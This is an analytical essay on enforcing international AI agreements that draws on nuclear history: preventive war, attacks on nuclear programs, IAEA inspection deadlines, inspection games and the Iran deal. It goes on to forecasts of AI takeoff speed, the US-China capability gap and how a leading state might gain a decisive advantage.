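The American atomic monopoly was much weaker in practice than it sounds. Declassified figures put the stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The early bombs were stored in pieces, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. As late as 1948, the Air Force had only about 30 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, and these needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of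 Western Europe.

The atomic monopoly did not give the United States much leverage in a crisis either. The Soviet Union began blockading West Berlin in June 1948 and continued for almost a year. Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

Some Americans did want to strike while they could. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the nuclear program of any country that was not a firm ally. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread in American postwar planning. Leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first violated a strong American ideal, so it is hard to say how close the idea came to being policy. The government rejected it in public. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called in August 1950 for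 a war to compel peace, the administration disowned the speech, and a week later President Truman told the country that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

There were both moral and military reasons to hold back. If the Joint Chiefs' committee was right, even a president with no scruples would have had good reason to refrain, so the case is weak evidence that a country with a decisive advantage would show the same restraint.

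American leaders also had poor information about how large their nuclear advantage was and how long it would last. Truman reportedly did not learn how small the stockpile was until April 1947. As late as the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and the American monopoly ended about four years before that. A government that believes it has years left has little reason to act now, so better intelligence about Soviet progress might have made preventive war more tempting.

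The American nuclear advantage may not have been shrinking. The American stockpile kept growing after the Soviet test and passed 1,100 bombs in 1953, when the Soviet Union had far fewer and could deliver only some of them. Given the damage each side could do to the other, the best time for the United States to attack may have come after its monopoly ended.

The years from 1950 to 1954 are a useful second test. American defense spending rose from $13.1 billion to $46.6 billion, and Van Evera, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, shows that policy grew tougher as spending rose. In 1950 and 1951, the United States planned only a mild response to a Soviet attack on Berlin, but from 1952 it planned a general war. In September 1953, President Eisenhower briefly wondered in a note to his secretary of state whether the United States had a duty to start a war at the most favorable moment, but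 he did not pursue the idea.

Van Evera argues that the United States held back because war looked costly, allies would have objected, and Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death. American leaders also expected their superiority to give way to parity, which they could accept, rather than inferiority. That last reason might not apply to AI. If a government believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would stay ahead permanently, it would not expect parity. No state has held the kind of advantage some people expect from AI, which the leader could use to extend its lead. An atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one, and keeping the monopoly by force would have meant occupying or inspecting the Soviet Union indefinitely.

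### Attacks on nuclear programs

A state can also attack a rival's weapons program without starting a full-scale war. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted the nuclear facilities of a country that had no nuclear weapons. The survey predates the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025. Its main cases are:

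| Attacker and date | Target | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | World War II |
| Iran, 1980 | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Iran-Iraq War |
| Israel, 1981 | Osiraq again | Surprise raid |
| Iraq, from 1984 | Iran's Bushehr power plant | Iran-Iraq War |
| United States, 1991 | Many Iraqi sites | Gulf War |
| United States, 1993 | Iraq's Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant | Dispute over UN inspections |
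| United States and Britain, 1998 | One Iraqi plant with tools for making centrifuges | Campaign against Iraq's weapons programs |
| Israel, 2007 | Syria's al Kibar reactor | Surprise raid |

Only four of the eight rows describe attacks outside a war. Of these, the 1993 strike is most like enforcement of an agreement. It punished Iraq for obstructing United Nations inspectors and set back one of its methods of enriching uranium. In 1991, by contrast, the United States did not attack some Iraqi facilities because it did not know that they existed or where they were.

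Governments have also considered attacking nuclear programs and then held back. Fuhrmann's examples include American plans against China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, Egyptian plans against Israel in 1967, a Soviet proposal to attack South Africa in the 1970s, and Indian and Pakistani plans against each other in the 1980s. All six targets built nuclear weapons, while Germany, Iraq and Syria, whose programs were attacked, never did. The attacks cannot be credited with the whole difference, because attackers tend to choose programs that are easy to stop. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel struck, and neither was close to a weapon.

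Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They found that the perceived threat mattered most in decisions to attack, meaning whether the other state seemed likely to use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

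A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the strongest signs of danger. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated its effect in their statistical model at 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. The 95 percent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict very probably raises the risk, but the size of the increase is uncertain because there are so few cases.

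The finding about the consequences of attacking is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own case histories. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it feared a larger war, and India held back from attacking Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. This may be because the study treats considering an attack and carrying it out as the same kind of event. Governments may choose which programs to consider bombing based on how threatening they are, then decide whether to go ahead based on the likely consequences.

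The nuclear record suggests that some enforcers of an AI agreement will act early, particularly against an old enemy with a single vulnerable site. It would be risky to count on this against a major power with dozens of data centers. Israel had time to deliberate and still destroy the al Kibar reactor before it ever operated, because a reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide from the air. An enforcer facing a secret software project might not get clear evidence until the project had succeeded.

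## The historical record: agreements designed around warning time

A country that wants a nuclear bomb first has to obtain uranium or plutonium, which usually takes large plants and months or years of work. Since 1946, the designers of nuclear agreements have tried to use this delay so that other countries learn of a violation while they can still respond. They have been more successful at creating warning time than at getting governments to use it.

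### The plans of 1946

In early 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, asked a group of scientists and managers led by David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report includes among its criteria that danger signals must come early enough for other nations to act, and it concludes that inspection alone could not achieve this. If countries ran their own mines and reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each country meant to do with the product. The report proposed an international authority that would own every dangerous operation, from mining uranium to making plutonium. Any nationally run uranium mine would then be a violation in itself, so governments would not have to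 wait for proof of misuse and would spend less time arguing about whether a discrepancy was a breach.

The group also tried to lengthen the time available to respond. The authority would keep its stockpiles small and, where possible, mix them with substances that made them useless for bombs. A country that diverted the fuel of one of the safer power reactors would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report estimates that a country seizing the authority's more dangerous plants would still need at least a year to make enough weapons to affect a war.

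The authority could not have defended a plant against its host country. Lilienthal's group therefore wanted to spread the plants among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs. A seizure would start a race, but the defector would have little or no lead. The plan relied less on punishing a violator than on denying it a decisive advantage.

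This balance would have taken years to build. Until then, the United States would have kept plants on its own soil, and the Acheson-Lilienthal report reassured Americans that they would be in a favorable position if the plan broke down during the transition. The Soviet Union could conclude that such a breakdown would leave it at a disadvantage.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the international authority but added automatic punishment, which went much further than Lilienthal's group had (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties, fixed in advance and not subject to any country's veto, for offenses such as seizing a plant or obstructing the authority. He warned that "to delay may be to die" and estimated that a country that seized a plant could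 have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Abolishing the veto would have removed one cause of delay, the need for all five great powers to agree. But Baruch did not specify what the punishment would be or who would carry it out. Punishing a country as strong as the Soviet Union could have meant a world war, and governments would have hesitated to risk one whatever the voting rules.

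The plan never got far enough to test this. A UN commission adopted it by 10 votes to 0 on December 30, 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, and the proposal failed within weeks.

### Detection without a response

By 1961, American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate concerned whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. The strategist Fred Iklé thought this neglected how governments would respond to a violation. In *After Detection*, Iklé (1961) argued that even certain detection will not deter a government unless it fears that its losses from the other side's reaction will outweigh its gains from the violation.

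With the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, when a defector could win for good, the others needed at least a 56 percent chance of stopping it in time. Suppose they detect 95 percent of breaches but act on only 40 percent of those. Their chance of stopping a defector is then 38 percent, and perfect detection would raise it only to 40 percent. Acting on 80 percent of detected breaches would raise it to 76 percent with no improvement in detection.

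Governments can find it hard to act even on good evidence. The violator will dispute it, and leaders who staked their reputation on an agreement may not want to declare it a failure. Answering a breach may also mean raising taxes for new weapons or risking a war, while ignoring it requires no sacrifice that year.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that these countries do not divert material from peaceful uses. It derives its detection deadlines in three steps.

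1. **How much material matters?** A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer exclude that a country could make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way.
2. **How fast could a country use it?** The conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.
3. **How soon must inspectors notice?** The timeliness goal is the agency's target for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity.

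The answers depend on the material. Uranium is useful for a bomb only if enough of it is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The agency calls uranium highly enriched when it is at least 20 percent uranium-235.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
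| The same in chemical compounds or fresh fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the country has already built its secret workshops, practiced with substitute materials and finished every other part of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon. If the agency is satisfied that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may allow itself more time.

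Under the first row of the table, a country that removed metal just after an inspection could finish the parts in 10 days, 20 days before the one-month deadline. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the conversion time against the Hiroshima bomb and estimated that Los Alamos made its last uranium parts in nine days or less. Cochran also objected that both the conversion time and the one-month goal are far too short for diplomacy. The country would have the parts before the agency's staff could finish a report to its board, let alone before the board could refer the case to the UN Security Council. In practice, limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals require.

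Inspectors also have to allow for honest mistakes. The 2001 glossary gives 5 percent or less as the usual false-alarm rate for the agency's statistical tests. At 5 percent, 200 tests of honest operators would produce about ten false alarms, and investigating them takes time that a real violator could use.

More frequent inspections therefore add little time to respond when a country already holds bomb-ready metal. Gaining more time requires keeping such material out of national hands, as Lilienthal's group had argued.

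### When to send the inspectors

Inspectors who cannot be everywhere also have to decide when to visit. Game theorists study this choice with inspection games, in which the inspector wants to discover a violation quickly and the violator wants to delay its discovery.

Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, analyzes a plant where a full count at the end of each year always reveals a theft, and where inspectors can make one extra visit during the year. Suppose first that they can come only at the end of month 4 or month 8. If the operator knew which, it could always arrange to have eight months before discovery. The inspectors do best to toss a coin:

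| Theft begins | Delay if they visit in month 4 | Delay if they visit in month 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 4 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Right after the month 4 date | 8 months | 4 months | 6 months |

If the inspectors can come at any moment without notice, the average falls to 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months. They never come later than about month 7.6, because by then the year-end count is close enough.

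The delay also determines how large the penalty must be. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) summarizes research that Avenhaus and Morton Canty published as *Playing for time* (2005). Suppose a violator gains 1 point for every month before discovery and then receives a penalty. To deter a violation, the penalty must exceed 6 points if the operator can see whether the visit has taken place, but 4.4 points are enough if it cannot. If the visit misses half of all violations, Avenhaus's formulas give 8 and 7.3 points instead.

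These games assume that the gain grows steadily and that the penalty always follows. A bomb is closer to all or nothing, which changes the best schedule. Suppose a violator needs just over four months to finish one. If it starts in month 7.7, it has 4.3 months before the year-end count, and it always succeeds under the schedule with the lowest average delay, which includes no inspections in that period. Choosing between months 4 and 8 by coin toss has a longer average delay, but it catches this violator half the time and catches a violator with any other starting date at least as often. Inspectors who face a short response window should therefore maximize the chance of discovery within it, even if the average delay gets longer.

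### Iran: a year of warning

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) is the clearest case of a deal designed around a response window. Its negotiators focused on breakout time, the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months, and they wanted to extend it to at least a year.

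To get there, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. It also shipped out nearly all of its enriched uranium and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67 percent. These limits were to expire in stages, mostly after 10 to 15 years.

The negotiators also set deadlines for the response:

- If inspectors asked to see a suspicious site, Iran could argue for at most 24 days before it had to let them in.
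- A party that thought Iran was cheating could take the matter through about 35 days of talks.
- It could then go to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

The last step, called snapback, addressed Baruch's problem by requiring the Council to vote to continue the relief. A veto could therefore only bring the sanctions back, so neither Russia nor China could use one to protect Iran.

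The three deadlines total 89 days, which would have used up all of the old breakout time but only a quarter of the new one. The remaining nine months were valuable because imposing sanctions does not immediately stop centrifuges. Sanctions have to hurt the economy enough to change a government's mind, which can take years. If they failed, the other powers would still need time to consider force.

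### Why the year was lost

The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the agency had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran stayed within those limits for about another year. From July 2019, it exceeded them one after another, usually announcing each step. In April 2021, it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days to make enough material for a bomb.

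The response window shrank from a year to less than two weeks while inspectors reported much of what was happening. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited until August 2025 to trigger snapback. The United States had tried to trigger it in 2020, but most of the Security Council rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the deal.

The Europeans had reasons to delay snapback, which guaranteed a quick result once started but did not require anyone to start it. They blamed Washington for the collapse and hoped to revive the agreement, while Iran threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if sanctions returned. Snapback also restored all the UN sanctions at once, which looked excessive for a small breach, and each new breach was only slightly worse than the one before.

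Israel attacked Iran without waiting for snapback. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors, and Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined the bombing nine days later.

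*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms, which by the agency's rule of thumb would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. That estimate dates from June 13, 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is, according to *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026).

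A second war began on February 28, 2026, and damaged more nuclear sites. In June, AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that the two countries were negotiating again in November. That month, the agency reported that the undamaged power plant at Bushehr was the only site it had inspected in the last quarter. It still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

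The strikes probably lengthened one part of the response window by making it slower for Iran to produce more highly enriched uranium. They also lengthened the detection lag by ending most of the monitoring that would reveal an attempt to use what it already had. The public evidence does not show which effect is larger. Nobody can now give a reliable breakout time, because it depends on whether Iran can recover the stockpile and has working centrifuges in a place outsiders don't know about.

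### Violations that others missed and violations they tolerated

The Soviet biological weapons program shows what happens when detection fails. The 1972 treaty banning such weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterward built a large secret program under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

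Clear evidence came only in 1989, 14 years after the treaty entered into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States responded mildly, complaining in private to avoid weakening the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But even a determined government could have done little in the 1970s about a program it did not know existed.

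German rearmament was a failure of enforcement rather than detection. Allied inspectors had found many breaches of the Versailles treaty before they left Germany in 1927, and Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy than the treaty allowed. In March 1936, German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in full view, and France and Britain did not force them out. The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told Parliament that November that calling for rearmament a few years earlier would have lost his party the election, which is the kind of political obstacle Iklé worried about.

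North Korea's case includes both problems. Within months of starting work there in 1992, inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it declared. The United States considered a strike but agreed in 1994 to a deal that succeeded in freezing the plutonium program for eight years. In late 2002, after American officials accused it of running a secret uranium program, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. It tested a bomb nearly four years later, in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after the test.

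The uranium program was much harder to detect. North Korea appears to have begun it in the 1990s, and outsiders did not see a working enrichment plant until North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists in 2010. But more certainty about the uranium program would not have removed the main obstacle to using force, which was North Korea's artillery threat to Seoul.

### What cartels can and cannot show

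There are few treaties between major powers, but companies have formed hundreds of price-fixing cartels. Like parties to a treaty, cartel members have to detect and punish cheating without help from a court, since price-fixing is usually illegal. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found in their review, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and others survive for more than a decade. Cheating sometimes ends them, but new competitors and disagreements over how to adapt to changing conditions are bigger problems.

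*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, 2001) uses notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s. The refiners standardized their terms of sale so that secret discounts would be easier to spot, but they did not fix prices directly. They used the meetings to decide whether a suspicious deal was really cheating. Cheating happened, but it led only to limited retaliation, not the permanent price war that grim trigger would predict.

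Members of the lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal-feed additive in the 1990s, reported their sales every month, and a company that had sold more than its share was supposed to compensate the others at the end of the year. If the reports were honest, the detection lag was about a month, but the sanction could come almost a year after the excess sales.

Such delays are tolerable because a cartel member that cheats for a few months gains little more than some extra sales. Its rivals still have their factories and can cut prices the following week. In repeated-game terms, no cheater reaches an absorbing state. Cartels support the theory's claim that slow and mild punishment can sustain cooperation when every lead is reversible, but they are poor evidence about a contest that one side can win for good. They may also make cooperation look easier than it is, because researchers know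 most about cartels that were organized enough to leave records.

### Slow detection or unwillingness to act

The dates make it possible to separate the two kinds of failure, at least roughly:

| Case | When others knew | What followed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspicion after about 5 years, strong evidence after 14 | Private complaints | Detection |
| German rearmament | Many breaches by 1927, open from 1935 | Little resistance until 1939 | Unwillingness |
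| North Korean plutonium | Within months in 1992, at once in 2002 | A freeze in 1994, UN sanctions after the 2006 test | Unwillingness after 2002 |
| North Korean uranium | After several years | Sanctions too late to stop it | Both |
| Iran's breaches from 2019 | Usually within days or weeks | Snapback after six years, force after almost six | Unwillingness |

In Germany, Iran and the North Korean plutonium case, faster detection would have changed little. The enforcers had years to act and used most of them to negotiate, disagree with each other or hope that the problem would not get worse. They did not always delay out of weakness, since a war over North Korea could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, and the European governments had reason to think that Iran was answering an American breach. But a government considering a violation can anticipate such reasons and conclude that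 the other governments will probably tolerate it.

This comparison probably understates how often detection fails, because the table cannot include violations that nobody discovered. If Pasechnik had stayed in the Soviet Union, historians might still attribute the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to contaminated meat.

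## Forecasts: how fast an AI lead could grow and whether it would be decisive

Forecasters disagree about how quickly a defector's AI lead would grow and whether it would become decisive. AI has no measure comparable to the centrifuge counts and uranium weights that outsiders could use to estimate Iran's breakout time.

### How a lead of months could grow

The advantage a country gets from a six-month lead in AI depends on how much progress happens in those six months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a country whose algorithms are six months ahead needs only about 40 percent of its rival's compute to get the same result. If progress became ten times as fast, six months would bring as much improvement as five years do now, and the leader would need less than a thousandth of its rival's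 compute.

Progress might speed up this much if AI systems took over AI research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion. AI improves vastly within months or years, mainly because it uses compute more efficiently and not because it gets more of it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages:

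1. AIs take over all of a project's coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster.
2. AIs come to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results.
3. AIs do all the research and keep improving their successors.

In the third stage, better AIs find better ideas, which lead to still better AIs. But the easiest ideas run out first. If research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, progress slows until more compute arrives. The model's simulations produce both outcomes.

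A made-up example shows how much this matters for a race between two countries. Suppose the follower starts the third stage six months after the leader, and the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes each of them four months. The table shows how many times as efficient the leader's AI is as the follower's:

| Months since the leader started | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 25% more time |
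|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 18 | 74 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The follower is six months behind in every cell, so an inspector who measured the lead in months would see no change even as the leader's advantage grew from 3-fold to 74-fold.

A slower takeoff could also produce a decisive lead, as Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, a one-year lead would equal 10 to 100 years of that era's progress. But a leader might not stay a full year ahead, because rivals could also learn to copy faster.

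### What could slow a takeoff

AIs that think and write code quickly still have to wait for chips to finish running their experiments. Suppose this waiting takes up 30 percent of a research project's time, and AIs do everything else 100 times as fast as people. The project then becomes only 3.26 times as fast. Infinitely fast AIs could raise that only to 3.33 unless they also reduced the waiting.

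AIs might need fewer experiments if they choose them better. This is why the AI Futures Project expects research taste to matter more than coding once compute becomes scarce. The blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a survey in which most AI researchers said they could work somewhat faster with many AI assistants but no extra compute. The post argues that such gains would compound into a takeoff of about a year. The survey is better evidence for the initial gain than for the compounding, which depends on how AIs would perform at research that no one has yet seen them do.

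Training also takes time, and a new algorithm does not make an AI smarter until the company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this step to its takeoff forecasting model in 2026, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the latest version of that model to test Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new AI model for research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. By the same calculation, a company that secretly ignored a 60-day rule would reach superintelligence about four months before an otherwise equal rival that obeyed it.

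Diffusion could keep a lead from growing at all. Rivals can steal a model or learn its methods from published research and departing employees. They can also train a model on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project warns that American companies' security is too weak to stop a determined government. If the United States raced to superhuman AI, China might therefore get it almost immediately afterward. Slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it mattered than racing would.

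A stolen model would not make the two sides equal, however. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China has less compute, so it might not be able to compete even with the same models. It could run fewer copies of them and fewer experiments.

### How fast forecasters expect takeoff to be

In late 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how long it would take to get from an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means an AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional. The AI Futures Project reports the model's output with Lifland's settings alongside the probabilities Lifland actually believed:

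| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's own numbers are higher because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. It also assumes that researchers will not switch to research that needs less compute. Even so, Lifland thought there was a 40 percent chance that takeoff would last at least three years, twice the 18 months in Gan's simulation.

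In the 2026 update, the added training time slowed takeoff, but new evidence on research taste suggested a faster one. Another forecaster at the project, Brendan Halstead, set a minimum of six months for a quarter of the simulated takeoffs to allow for unforeseen delays. Halstead also capped the length of many of the slow takeoffs because the model still leaves out automated hardware research.

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AIs achieve a given level of performance. Those trends are easier to measure than research taste, but human researchers produced most of them. Lifland and colleagues think taste would drive an explosion, so they model it directly, although they have less data on it. They also allow for growth in a project's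 compute.

Forecasters can at least compare their assumptions about when takeoff will begin with work that people are doing now. Kokotajlo's median estimate in 2026 was that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. To replace them all, it would have to make them about 20 times as fast. The gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and at that rate it would take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19.

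The starting speed is disputed, though. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 times. With the same doubling time, the wait would be 33 months from a starting speed of 1.2 and 13 months from a starting speed of 4.

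The doubling time is no more certain. An earlier survey of Anthropic staff gave 1.25, which suggests extremely rapid growth over seven months. Some of that apparent growth may come from differences between the surveys, or from employees overestimating their own productivity. The earlier survey covered 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and gave a median, while the later figure is a geometric mean.

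### How far China is behind

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models changed a lot during 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Stanford University's comparison of scores from Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and a few months later China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about half that. In December, Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", 2026) discussed a new ranking from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that showed a much wider gap.

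| Month in 2026 | Source of the figure | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford, from Arena scores | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| October | China Daily | About 3% |
| December | Artificial Analysis | 65 points to 47 |

The percentages measure different things. On the usual scale for ratings like Arena's, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent is 39 divided by a rating of more than 1,400 points, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing which model people prefer.

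The December figure reflects a new test as well as new models. In late October, Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning problems, scientific research tasks and real software engineering to its test, and kept more of the questions private. A Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot had ranked fourth in the world on the old version, but the highest-ranked Chinese model in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth. Qi thinks the harder test reveals a gap that older ones missed, and suspects that American companies are starting to benefit from AI that improves itself. The first claim is plausible, but a change of test cannot establish the second.

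A lead measured in months is more useful for enforcement, because an enforcer can compare it with the time a sanction takes. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is near the middle of the range. In its 2026 update, the project cites a capability index that put the gap at about four months, but considers this too small because no Chinese model seemed to have matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released that April. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

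These comparisons mostly use released models. If American companies keep their best models for internal research longer than Chinese companies do, or the reverse, the true gap could be quite different.

More compute does not translate directly into a longer lead. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's compute, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. A government that pooled its country's chips in one project could improve its position relative to its rival.

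Policy could also change the length of the lead. Anthropic argues that stricter export controls and limits on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit from weaker foreign competition, but the mechanism is plausible, since both measures would make China rely more on its own chips and ideas. Even that lead would be shorter than the AI Futures Project thinks safety requires. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably need China's cooperation.

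### Routes to a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage strictly, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, mainly because the leader would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept.

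In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways an AI leader could prevent a rival's nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the rival's leaders from ordering a launch, or intercept the missiles after launch.

AI could help find hidden weapons by combining readings from thousands of sensors to pick out faint signs of a submarine that human analysts would miss. It could also search satellite images for truck-mounted missile launchers. Winter-Levy considers this a more natural task for AI because militaries already have more images than people can examine. But submarines are hard to detect because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. The defender can also make detection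 harder by playing recordings of submarines underwater, building decoy launchers or hanging netting over roads.

The attacker would have to find nearly everything. If a rival had eight submarines at sea and the attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, it would have only a 66 percent chance of finding all eight. According to Winter-Levy, a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

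**Cyber operations.** An attacker might disrupt the networks that connect leaders to their weapons, even if a bunker hundreds of meters underground may survive a missile. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think cyberattacks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. Delaney notes that governments can physically disconnect these systems from outside networks. An attacker also can't rehearse against the real system without risking discovery.

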